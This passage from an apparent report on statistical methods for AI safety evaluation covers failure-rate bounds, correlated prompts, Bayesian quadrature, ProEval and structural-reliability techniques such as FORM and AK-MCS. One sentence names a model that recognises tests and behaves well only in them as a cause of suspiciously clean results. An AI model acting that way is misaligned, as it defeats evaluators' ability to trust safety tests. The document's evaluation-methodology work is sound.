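All of these calculations assume independent runs, but evaluators often write many prompts from one template, and results within such a family of prompts tend to agree. If each family has m prompts and the correlation within it is ρ, Kaur's correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 runs count as about 88, which raises the upper bound after zero failures from 0.0099 to about 0.033. Kaur describes this as a first-order approximation and prefers to model the correlation itself.

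Published results rarely give enough detail for even the rough correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

Salako and Zhao let the assessor be unsure whether runs are independent. Besides the failure probability p, their model has a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. Independent runs have λ = p, and a higher λ makes results cluster. At λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every one. The chance of a clean result is then 1 − p for any number of runs, so 300 clean runs are no more informative than one.

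Suppose the evaluator who was 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴ also assigns a 5% probability to clustering. The worst prior places that 5% on a system with p just above 10⁻³ and λ = 1. The guaranteed confidence that p is at most 10⁻³ is then 91% after 300 clean runs. It peaks at about 93% after roughly 2,200 runs and falls to 87% after 10,000, below the 90% held before testing. Even a system with p = 10⁻⁴ would probably have failed at least once in 10,000 runs, so a perfect record starts to become evidence that something is wrong with the tests.

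Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with all three Beta priors they tried. Possible explanations for a suspiciously long run of tests without a failure include tests that are too easy, a judge that misses failures, and a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur's paper is about how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. If the rate is either p or a fraction r of p, then n clean runs multiply the odds of the higher rate by

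Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

A Λ₀ of 1 means no evidence. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Kaur uses r = 0.5 because safety reports most often claim that the rate has halved.

Given a maximum number of tests N and a required change in the odds, τ, there is a boundary rate below which no clean result is strong enough:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

For a twofold change in the odds (τ = 0.5) and a halved failure rate, p_min is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ with 100,000 prompts and 0.0046 with 300 runs. The second value is about 14 times the failure probability in the running example. An easier comparison helps little, because even comparing p with a system that never fails only halves p_min. A judge that also flags milder outputs helps more, since it raises the rate of the counted event, but then the result is about those milder outputs.

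Kaur also calculates a crossing rate, at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, it is 1.33 × 10⁻³. Above that rate the clean result is stronger evidence, 1.4 times as strong at a rate of 1%. But at 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so by Kaur's formula a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only between the crossing rate and twice that rate. No number of clean runs can prove that a system can never produce some output, though one reproducible failure refutes that claim.

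The audit in the same paper applies these formulas to eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 items to have less than a 5% chance of recording no failures, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 items, and none of the eight is that large. At that rate, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would record no failures 59% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between one model with a 1% harm rate and another with a 0.5% rate would require about 3,700 prompts per model, more than any of the suites contains.

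These calculations take only the size from each suite and assume the harm rates. Two of the suites are not designed to elicit harmful outputs, since XSTest measures unnecessary refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore best read as a check on sample sizes.

Kaur's boundary applies to tests that wait for failures to turn up. A skilled red team that adapts its attempts can provide much stronger evidence if it usually succeeds against a dangerous model and usually fails against a safe one. With success rates of 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1/0.9, or about one ninth. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean runs if the dangerous model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the safe model on 0.05%. But if the team also breaks 90% of safe models, its failure to break this one leaves the odds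 unchanged, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a test informative.

These success rates are only illustrative. To measure the first, a laboratory must run the same procedure on a model it knows to be dangerous, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report the result. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt depends on the ones before. Even a very informative campaign only helps the evaluator decide whether the model is dangerous or acceptable, not how often ordinary inputs lead to failure.

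### The 1993 arguments about very reliable software

Software engineers had the same statistical problem decades earlier, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A single copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

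Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six bugs found in one experimental program. They calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without observing joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An evaluator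 who multiplies an agent's failure rate by a monitor's miss rate is also assuming independence.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. A system that receives one input a month but can be tested ten times a second could meet the requirement after 16 days of testing. By contrast, the AI agents in this report are slow to test and used often.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t. To give even odds that it will run for a billion hours, the observer therefore needs a billion hours of testing without failure, or a strong prior belief that the program is reliable. They doubted that anyone could justify such a belief. For example, if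 a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the chance of failure is still 14%.

Tests can still support more modest claims. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the main protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. According to Bishop and colleagues, the regulators accepted 10⁻³ after reviewing the rest of the plant's safety systems, and extensive testing later supported that figure with high confidence.

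Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and found their basic message still valid. They denied reports that they had set a fixed numerical limit, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the judge could be trusted. They also put more emphasis on evidence that a program has no faults at all, which formal proofs can provide more naturally than testing can.

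By then their argument had two groups of critics. Some practitioners thought it infeasible to put a probability on failures caused by design faults, and called for better assurance practices without quantifying their effect. Others defended certifying aircraft software without estimating a probability of failure, on the grounds that proving 10⁻⁹ was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini replied to both that choosing between certification methods already means judging which one makes accidents less likely, so leaving out the probabilities only hides the uncertainty.

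An engineer can load a beam beyond its normal limit and conclude that it will hold under ordinary loads, because stress affects a beam continuously. Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 1993 that software usually lacks this continuity, and that its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Attempts to improve on counting by using surrogates rely on this kind of continuity, and how much of it AI systems have is an empirical question.

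## Bayesian quadrature: estimating an average risk with a Gaussian process

Counting failures ignores which conditions were tested. If an agent handles a task safely under moderate time pressure, it will probably handle a nearly identical task safely too, and an evaluator who can quantify how likely this is may need fewer runs. Bayesian quadrature does this with a Gaussian process, but its estimate and stated uncertainty are only as reliable as the prior.

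### From a prior on the function to a posterior on its average

Let h(x) be the result of testing input x. It can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the elicitation probability r(x), or a severity score. The evaluator wants the average

R = ∫ h(x) f(x) dx,

where f is the density of the input distribution, as before. If h is the yes-or-no result, R is the failure probability p.

The evaluator starts with a Gaussian process prior on h, which has a mean function m(x) and a kernel k(x, x′). Under this prior, the results at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The result at x has mean m(x), and the results at x and x′ have covariance k(x, x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

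k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

Here s sets how far results typically are from the mean, and the length-scale ℓ sets how close two tests must be for their results to be similar. The results of two tests have a correlation of 0.61 if the tests are one length-scale apart, and 0.01 if they are three length-scales apart.

Suppose the evaluator has tested inputs x₁, …, xₙ and collected the results in a vector y. Let K be the matrix of prior covariances between the tested inputs, k_X(x) the vector of covariances between x and each of them, and m_X their prior means. The posterior is another Gaussian process, with mean and covariance

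mₙ(x) = m(x) + k_X(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m_X),

kₙ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k_X(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k_X(x′).

The first formula moves the prediction at x away from the prior mean, towards the results of similar tests. The second reduces the uncertainty near each test. It doesn't contain y, so the uncertainty depends on where the tests were and not on their results.

An integral is a kind of weighted sum, and a weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal. R therefore has a normal posterior, and averaging the two formulas over the input distribution gives its mean and variance. The calculation needs the *kernel mean*

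z(x) = ∫ k(x, x′) f(x′) dx′,

which is the covariance between the result at x and the average R. It is large if x resembles many of the inputs that are likely to occur. With z for the vector of its values at the tested inputs,

E[R | y] = m̄ + zᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m_X),

Var[R | y] = c − zᵀ K⁻¹ z,

where m̄ is the average of m over the input distribution and c = ∫ z(x) f(x) dx is the prior variance of R.

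If the prior mean is 0, the estimate is a weighted sum of the test results, with weights w = K⁻¹z. Counting gives every test weight 1/n, whereas Bayesian quadrature gives less weight to tests that nearly duplicate each other and more to a test that represents a large part of the input distribution.

The integrals for z and c have exact solutions only for certain pairs of kernel and input distribution, such as a squared exponential kernel with normally distributed inputs. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) describe this as a severe limitation in *Bayesian Quadrature*. When the inputs are prompts, the evaluator can replace both integrals with averages over a large sample of logged prompts, which requires computing kernel values but no further tests.

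If repeated runs of the same test can give different results, the evaluator adds the variance of that noise to the diagonal of K. Mahsereci and Karvonen found little research on quadrature with noisy results. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model in which the same prompt can give different outcomes on repeated runs, and uses the model's uncertainty to decide which prompt to run next.

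### A worked example with one parameter

Take a single task parameter x with a standard normal distribution, a prior mean of 0, and a squared exponential kernel with s = 1 and ℓ = 1. The two integrals are then

z(x) = (1/√2) exp(−x²/4) and c = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

With one test, at x = 0, K is the number 1 and z(0) is 0.707. The variance of R falls from 0.577 to 0.577 − 0.707² = 0.077, and the estimate of R is 0.707 times the test result.

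Next, we add tests at 1.73 and −1.73. The kernel mean is 0.334 at both. Each new test has a covariance of 0.223 with the test at 0, and their covariance with each other is 0.0025. Solving Kw = z gives a weight of 0.620 for the middle test and 0.195 for each outer one. The variance is 0.5774 − (0.620 × 0.707 + 2 × 0.195 × 0.334) ≈ 0.0086, so the standard deviation is 0.092.

As a check, suppose h(x) is cos x, whose average under the standard normal is 0.607. The single test gives an estimate of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and the three tests give 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The true value is within one standard deviation of both estimates.

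If h is a draw from this prior, the average of n random tests has an expected squared error of 0.423/n, so matching the three chosen tests would take about 49 random ones. The saving comes from the assumption that h varies smoothly on a scale of 1, because the three chosen tests contain no more data than any other three.

The positions 0 and ±1.73 come from the three-point Gauss–Hermite rule, a classical integration rule that is exact for polynomials up to degree five. They aren't the best positions for this kernel, as the table shows.

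| Positions of the tests | Variance of R | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.28 |
| 0, 1.73, −1.73 | 0.0086 | 0.092 |
| 0, 1.56, −1.40 (chosen one at a time) | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
| 0, 1.30, −1.30 (chosen together) | 0.00065 | 0.025 |

### Choosing the next test

The fourth row of the table comes from *active selection*, in which the evaluator picks each test to reduce the variance of R as much as possible. After n tests without noise, a further test at x would reduce it by

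zₙ(x)² / kₙ(x, x), where zₙ(x) = ∫ kₙ(x, x′) f(x′) dx′.

The numerator is large where a test result would be informative about the average. The denominator is the remaining uncertainty at x itself. In the example, the rule puts the first test at 0, the second at 1.56 (or −1.56, equally good) and the third at about −1.40. Choosing all three together leaves only a quarter as much variance, because the one-at-a-time rule places the second test without allowing for a third. Planning several tests ahead is harder to compute, and Mahsereci and Karvonen know of only one attempt at it in Bayesian quadrature.

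Neither zₙ nor kₙ contains the results. So if the kernel's parameters are fixed, the evaluator can work out all 300 inputs before the first run and do the runs in parallel, which helps when one run takes over an hour. But the plan then can't adapt to what the agent does. If run 20 ends in a near miss, run 21 uses the same input it would have used after a safe run.

The results affect the plan only if the evaluator uses them to refit s and ℓ. Some fitting is necessary because, with fixed parameters, the variance is the same for a flat function as for one that swings wildly between the tested inputs. Evaluators usually choose the parameters that make the observed results most likely. A fit to very few results can be badly wrong, so they start with a handful of tests chosen without using the Gaussian process.

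How much the test positions matter depends on how smooth the function is. Mahsereci and Karvonen combined five kernels with five ways of placing tests and tried them on families of 50 one-dimensional functions. For smooth functions, random placement gave the largest errors with every kernel, and a classical rule that puts more tests near the ends of the range gave the smallest. That rule had little advantage for rough functions.

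### Warped versions

A normal distribution extends below zero, but a failure probability and most severity scores cannot. *Warped* Bayesian quadrature puts the Gaussian process on a transformed function instead. Adachi, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Bayesian Inference with Batch Bayesian Quadrature via Kernel Recombination*, use a square-root version from earlier work,

h(x) = α + ½ q(x)²,

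where q is a Gaussian process and α is a small constant, set to 0.8 times the lowest result so far. Since q² cannot be negative, h never falls below α. The price is that h is no longer a Gaussian process and its integral has no exact posterior. The usual approximation treats h as a Gaussian process after all, with

mean α + ½ mq(x)² and covariance mq(x) kq(x, x′) mq(x′),

where mq and kq are the posterior mean and covariance of q.

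The covariance of h now contains mq, which depends on the results. Uncertainty is large where the predicted value is far above α and small where it is close to α. Choosing tests where uncertainty is large therefore puts more of them in regions where earlier tests gave high scores, including near misses, as an evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour would want.

An adaptive plan is less convenient than one fixed in advance, but Adachi and colleagues recover some of the convenience by choosing tests in batches. They draw a large set of candidates from a mixture of the input distribution and the regions where the Gaussian process is most uncertain, then pick a small weighted subset that represents the set well. The evaluator can run the batch in parallel, update the Gaussian process and choose another batch. They applied the method to statistical problems such as comparing models of lithium-ion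 batteries. Other warps include an exponential, which cannot represent a result of exactly 0, and a probit transformation.

### Many dimensions

With one parameter, a single test at the centre removed 87% of the variance of R. With d independent parameters and the same kernel, the share removed is (√3/2)^d, which is 75% for two parameters and 24% for ten. For the 200-dimensional latent vectors that Eshra and colleagues used to generate prompts, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. A length-scale of 5 instead of 1 would raise the share to 86%, but the evaluator would then have to believe that behaviour changes very slowly in all 200 directions.

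The theory gives a similar picture. For a Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the function should be, Mahsereci and Karvonen prove that the expected error with n random tests, spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, shrinks at least as fast as

n^−(1/2 + ν/d),

provided that h is as smooth as the kernel assumes. With ν = 5/2 and one dimension, the error falls as n⁻³, so doubling the number of tests divides it by eight. With 200 dimensions the exponent is −0.51, practically the same as the −½ of simple counting. The smoothness condition also becomes more demanding. It requires roughly ν + d/2 derivatives, which for 200 dimensions is more than 100.

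If the length-scale is short compared with the distances between tests, each result gives almost no information about the other tests or about untested inputs. With a fixed prior mean, the estimate then stays close to that mean whatever the results are. It is safer to treat the prior mean as unknown and estimate it from the data, because every test then gets a weight of about 1/n and Bayesian quadrature reduces to counting.

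The other standard complaint about Gaussian processes is that computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests, but this doesn't matter for 300 tests. Mahsereci and Karvonen conclude that a typical application of Bayesian quadrature has few evaluations, few dimensions and a simple input distribution. Outside some special cases, they don't consider it a serious competitor to random sampling in high dimensions. Prompts are high-dimensional however they are described, so a kernel for them needs more information than distance alone.

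### ProEval: learning the prior from other models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, takes that information from earlier evaluations. Language models tend to fail the same questions. If the models that failed question 12 also tended to fail question 40, a new model's result on one is evidence about its result on the other, even if the questions look nothing alike.

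The framework has two ways of building the prior. The first uses *score features*. When other models have already answered every question in a benchmark, the prior mean for each question is the share of those models that failed it, and the kernel between two questions is the covariance of their scores across the models. The second uses text embeddings, so that similar prompts get similar predictions, and it works for questions that no model has answered before. The embeddings can be raw or tuned by a small neural network trained on old evaluation results. With either prior, the framework picks questions by variance reduction.

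Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, law, images and safety, scoring each failure 1 and each success 0. The safety benchmarks measure whether a model's judgements of toxic or unsafe content agree with those of human raters, not whether the model itself behaves dangerously. Each benchmark had between 700 and 2,000 questions, so the main budget of 1% of the questions allowed only 7 to 20 tests.

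The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash at that budget, averaged here over the nine benchmarks.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Benchmarks with a smaller error than random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, simple average | 6.7 | – |
| Score features, random questions | 2.7 | 9 of 9 |
| Score features, chosen questions | 1.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Tuned embeddings, chosen questions | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |
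| Raw embeddings, chosen questions | 10.6 | 2 of 9 |
| Raw embeddings, benchmark new to all models | 7.1 | 6 of 9 |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing how other models did on the same questions, which alone cuts the average error from 6.7 points to 2.7. Actively selecting the questions cuts it further, to 1.5. Embeddings did no better than random sampling on average. When no model had taken the benchmark before, raw embeddings did better on six of the nine benchmarks but much worse on DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety, where their error was 26 points against 10. The figures for actively selected questions come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

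On four benchmarks with one target model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the framework needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. With score features, one or two tests were often enough. Two yes-or-no results are too few to measure a failure rate that precisely, so nearly all of the precision comes from the prior. The prior is useful when the target model fails about as often as similar models do, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in this experiment.

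In an experiment without any training on past results, combining the embedding of each question with an embedding of the target model's reasoning reduced the error on six of seven benchmarks, though only very slightly on DICES. But predicting results for untested questions then requires the model's reasoning on those questions too, so the evaluator has to run the model on every question and saves only the grading.

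Huang and colleagues also use the same Gaussian process to look for failures. They search only among questions the model is likely to fail, and pick the most uncertain of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 30% of the questions selected this way produced failures, compared with 7% of random ones. As with red teaming, the 30% rate describes the selected questions and not the benchmark as a whole.

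### What the theorem guarantees

ProEval includes a theorem that bounds the error from learning the prior instead of knowing it. The theorem assumes that the score functions of all the models, including the target, are independent draws from one Gaussian process. Under this assumption, the estimate is unbiased, and with probability 1 − δ it differs from the estimate under the true prior by at most a′√(κ + σ²), where κ bounds the prior variance of any single result and σ² is the noise variance. The factor a′ grows with the number of questions M and shrinks with the number of source models N.

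According to the paper, the bound is non-vacuous only if N grows faster than M. The experiments had at most 15 source models and at least 700 questions. With seven tests on 700 questions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an a′ of about 660, so the permitted error is in the hundreds for a quantity between 0 and 1. If κ + σ² is 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, bringing the bound below 1 would take more than half a million source models. With 15 source models and 13 or more tests, the formula gives no bound.

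Huang and colleagues suggest that a developer could have more models than questions, since every checkpoint and every training configuration counts as a model. But checkpoints from one training run are closely related, so they are hardly independent draws. The theorem also does not bound how far the estimate is from the true failure rate if the target model does not belong with the others.

### Borrowing from the wrong models

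Huang and colleagues ran into that last problem when they built the prior for GSM8K from different pairs of source models. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best ones, and the best pair depended on the target. They call it *negative transfer* when the borrowed data make the estimate worse.

To avoid it, the framework groups models by their pattern of errors on other benchmarks and uses only those in the target's group. If the group has fewer than three models, the framework gives no estimate. An analysis on one benchmark flagged GPT-3.5 Turbo as an outlier. The warning was needed, because when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the target, score features with active selection gave a larger error than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the error was 12 points, compared with 8 for random sampling.

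This matters more for safety testing than for measuring progress in mathematics. Evaluators usually test a new model because it might have abilities or tendencies that earlier models lacked, so it is unlikely to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Two models can make identical mistakes on school mathematics and behave very differently with access to a production server, so grouping models by ordinary benchmarks does little to solve the problem.

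Score features also miss failures that no earlier model had, which are the ones the evaluator is looking for. If every source model passed a question, its prior mean and variance are 0, and it has no covariance with any other question. Active selection will never choose it, because testing it cannot reduce the variance of R. If the evaluator tests it anyway and the new model fails, the result has no influence through K⁻¹ on any prediction, and the estimate does not change.

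Results from earlier models can be used without this kind of assumption. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also uses past results to choose questions, but it corrects for that choice so that its confidence intervals have the stated coverage in large samples, even if the model of past results is poor. The gain is smaller, with the method matching random sampling using as few as a fifth of the questions. The large-sample condition matters here too, because the approximation is unreliable when the tests contain few failures or none.

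### When failures are rare

All of these results concern failure rates of several per cent or more. The agent in the running example has p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, so ProEval's target precision of one percentage point is useless for it. An evaluator who ran no tests and reported a failure probability of 0 would be off by 0.034 percentage points, about a thirtieth of that target.

The normal posterior also allows negative risks, which are impossible. In the example with one parameter, suppose h is 1 if x is at least 3.5 and 0 otherwise. The tests at 0 and ±1.73 all give 0. The estimate of R is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.092, so a 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18. Half of the posterior probability is on negative risks, and the upper end of the interval is nearly 800 times the true value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

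Fitting the kernel to the data makes this worse. The most likely value of s² is yᵀK₁⁻¹y/n, where K₁ is the kernel matrix for s = 1. If every result is 0, this value is also 0, and the credible interval shrinks to a single point at zero risk. The square-root warp has the same problem. If q is 0 at every test, its posterior mean is 0 everywhere, and so is the approximate variance of h. After 300 runs without a failure, either method would therefore estimate zero risk with no uncertainty, while the simplest confidence bound still allows a failure probability of almost 1%.

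A Gaussian process is also a poor description of a function that is 0 almost everywhere and jumps to 1. Huang and colleagues chose it for their yes-or-no scores because it keeps the formulas exact. They also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which is designed for such data, but its errors of 16.5 points on the reasoning benchmark StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP were worse than their main method's. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 had mixed results. On SVAMP, several rounded variants had an error of 4.1 points, apparently because they rounded every prediction to 0 for a model that fails about 4% of the questions. The convergence guarantees don't help either, because they require more smoothness than a function with a jump has, even in one dimension.

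In the full running example, the estimate depends on where the tests are. If the evaluator draws the 300 tasks at random, there is a 90% chance that every result is 0. In that case, a prior mean of 0 gives an estimate of 0 for any kernel, because the estimate is a weighted sum of zeros. With any other prior mean, the estimate is the part of that mean that the tests have not cancelled.

An evaluator who can construct tasks with chosen parameter values can get a better estimate. The Gauss–Hermite rule, which Bayesian quadrature approaches as the length-scale grows, can be applied on a grid of 17 values for each of the two parameters, which requires 289 runs. The grid reaches almost seven standard deviations from the average task. The agent fails on 120 of the runs, and the weighted estimate is 3.45 × 10⁻⁴, almost exactly the true value.

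This is mostly luck, because the grid has values at 3.07 and 3.90 standard deviations and none in between. The estimate would have been the same if both failure boundaries had been anywhere in that gap, which covers true failure probabilities from about 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻³. The posterior variance would not reflect this uncertainty, since it is 0 in the limit of a long length-scale. Grids also quickly become impractical as parameters are added. With nine parameters, even two values for each would take 512 runs.

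Graded severity scores give the Gaussian process more information than yes-or-no results. If we test the agent at time pressures of −1.73, 0 and 1.73, with the clarity of the instructions held at its average, all three runs are safe, and a yes-or-no score would record nothing more. The limit-state function g has values of 3.7, 3.5 and 1.77 at these pressures. A straight line through the last two reaches 0 at a pressure of 3.5, exactly where the agent starts to fail.

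Averaging these scores would not give p, so the evaluator has to fit the Gaussian process to g and then estimate how much of the input distribution lies where g is likely to be negative. The accuracy of the Gaussian process therefore matters far more near the boundary than anywhere else.

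## Locating the boundary of failure: methods from structural reliability

The failure probability p depends only on the sign of g. If the agent handles a task safely, p is the same whether g is 2 or 3 on that task, so a surrogate can be wrong by a whole unit there without changing the estimate of p. Close to g = 0, a much smaller error can misclassify a failure as safe. Wang, Lin and Li (2015), in *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, point out that making a surrogate accurate everywhere uses many tests in regions that don't matter.

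Structural engineers therefore try to learn where g crosses zero, then use the surrogate to estimate how much of the input distribution lies beyond that boundary.

Engineers often need to estimate very small probabilities. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) reports that a memory cell in a chip must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, because millions of cells have to work together. An AI developer who wants a million-input deployment to be free of catastrophic failures has the same problem.

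### The nearest failing point

The *first-order reliability method* (FORM), which engineers have used since the 1970s, reduces the whole boundary to one point. It has four steps:

1. Put every input variable on the standard normal scale, as described earlier for scenario parameters. The average task is then at the origin.
2. Find the point on the boundary g = 0 that is closest to the origin. The normal density falls with distance, so this is the most probable failing point. Engineers call it the *design point*.
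3. Measure its distance from the origin. This distance is the *reliability index*, β.
4. Replace the boundary with a flat surface that touches it at the design point. The standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so the probability beyond a flat surface at distance β is p ≈ Φ(−β).

An index of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻³, an index of 4 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and an index of 5 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

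The usual algorithms find the design point by following the slope of g. In the running example, the evaluator runs the agent on the average task and then on two tasks that each change one parameter slightly. These three runs show that g is 3.5 for the average task, that it falls by 1 for each unit of time pressure, and that a small change in clarity has no effect. At that slope, g would reach zero at a time pressure of 3.5. Three more runs confirm that g is 0 there and that the slope has not changed. After six runs, the evaluator has β = 3.5 and p ≈ 2.33 × 10⁻⁴.

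This is 68% of the true value, far closer than counting could get with 300 runs. The missing 32% comes from the other failure region, where the instructions are very unclear. A search that started from a task with a clarity of −1 would have found that region instead, with β = 3.7 and p ≈ 1.08 × 10⁻⁴, and missed the one caused by time pressure. An evaluator who ran both searches could add the two estimates and get almost exactly the true value. But neither result shows that another region exists, so the evaluator doesn't know how many searches are enough.

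*Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) notes that the accuracy of FORM depends on how closely the real boundary resembles the assumed shape, so its estimate may not approach the true p however many runs the evaluator adds. FORM also provides no measure of its own error.

FORM may be least accurate for systems that people have already tried to make safe. Buckingham and colleagues observe that a design with the lowest possible failure probability lies between at least d + 1 equally probable failure points, where d is the number of parameters. If the regions around these points are similar in size, FORM's estimate is only about a third of the true failure probability with two parameters and an eleventh with ten. Something similar could happen with an AI model whose developers always fix the most common failure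 first, since the remaining failures would tend to be about equally rare.

### Adding curvature

The *second-order reliability method* (SORM) replaces the flat surface with a curved one. A common version multiplies the first-order result by a correction for each direction along the boundary:

p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

where κᵢ is the curvature in direction i, positive if the boundary bends away from the origin and negative if it bends towards it. Even slight curvature matters when there are many parameters. With ten parameters, β = 3.5 and a curvature of 0.1 in all nine directions, p is about a quarter of the first-order estimate. With a curvature of −0.1, it is about seven times that estimate.

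*Parallel adaptive Bayesian quadrature for rare event estimation*, by Dang, Wei and colleagues, compares both methods on a simulated oscillator with six uncertain properties. A billion simulations gave a failure probability of 5.17 × 10⁻⁶. FORM gave 5.45 × 10⁻⁶ after 80 runs, and SORM gave 5.25 × 10⁻⁶ after 160. In the running example, SORM gives the same estimate as FORM because the boundary is already flat at the design point. FORM's error there comes from missing a failure region elsewhere, which a curvature correction at one point cannot fix.

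### Learning the boundary with a surrogate

A Gaussian process can represent a boundary with several separate parts. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, introduced what is now the standard way to fit one for this purpose. The name stands for active learning, Kriging (geostatisticians' term for prediction with a Gaussian process) and Monte Carlo simulation. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, found that most newer methods change one or more parts of AK-MCS or of a slightly older, related method.

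For the running example, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a population of a million tasks from the input distribution, without running the agent on them.
2. Run the agent on about a dozen of these tasks and record g.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. It gives every task in the population a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ.
4. Estimate p as the share of the population with μ at or below 0.
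5. Calculate U = |μ|/σ for every task and find the task with the smallest U.
6. If the smallest U is at least 2, stop. Otherwise, run the agent on that task and return to step 3.

The *learning function* U is the number of standard deviations between the surrogate's prediction and zero, so Φ(−U) is the probability that the prediction has the wrong sign. A task with a predicted g of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a U of 3 and a 0.13% chance of being a failure. If the prediction is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, U is 1 and the chance is 16%. A third task, with a prediction of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, is predicted to be closer to failure than either, but its U is 5, so testing it would reveal almost nothing new about its sign. The algorithm picks the second task because it has the lowest U.

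If learning stops at U = 2, the surrogate gives each task in the population at most a 2.3% chance of being misclassified. Menz, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment*, consider this rule too strict in most cases, because the size of the population also limits the accuracy of the estimate. A million tasks from the running example contain about 340 failures, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 5.4% even if the surrogate classifies every task correctly. Menz and colleagues estimate the surrogate's error and the sampling error separately, then reduce whichever is larger. Enlarging the population reduces the sampling error without further runs of the agent.

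Another stopping rule uses the whole population of tasks. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, sums Φ(−U) over all tasks to get the expected number of misclassified ones, and stops when this is at most 2% of the number of predicted failures in two consecutive rounds. In the running example, that allows about seven misclassified tasks. Both rules rely on the surrogate's own σ, and some of Yeh's runs met the 2% rule while missing an entire failure region.

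A standard benchmark, the four-branch function, gives an idea of how many tests AK-MCS would need for the running example. The function has two inputs and four failure regions, with a total failure probability of 4.46 × 10⁻³. When Dang and colleagues applied AK-MCS to it 20 times, the method needed 109 runs of the function on average, and the mean estimate was 4.44 × 10⁻³. The running example also has two inputs but only two failure regions, both with straight boundaries, so 300 runs should be more than enough to reduce the error to several per cent.

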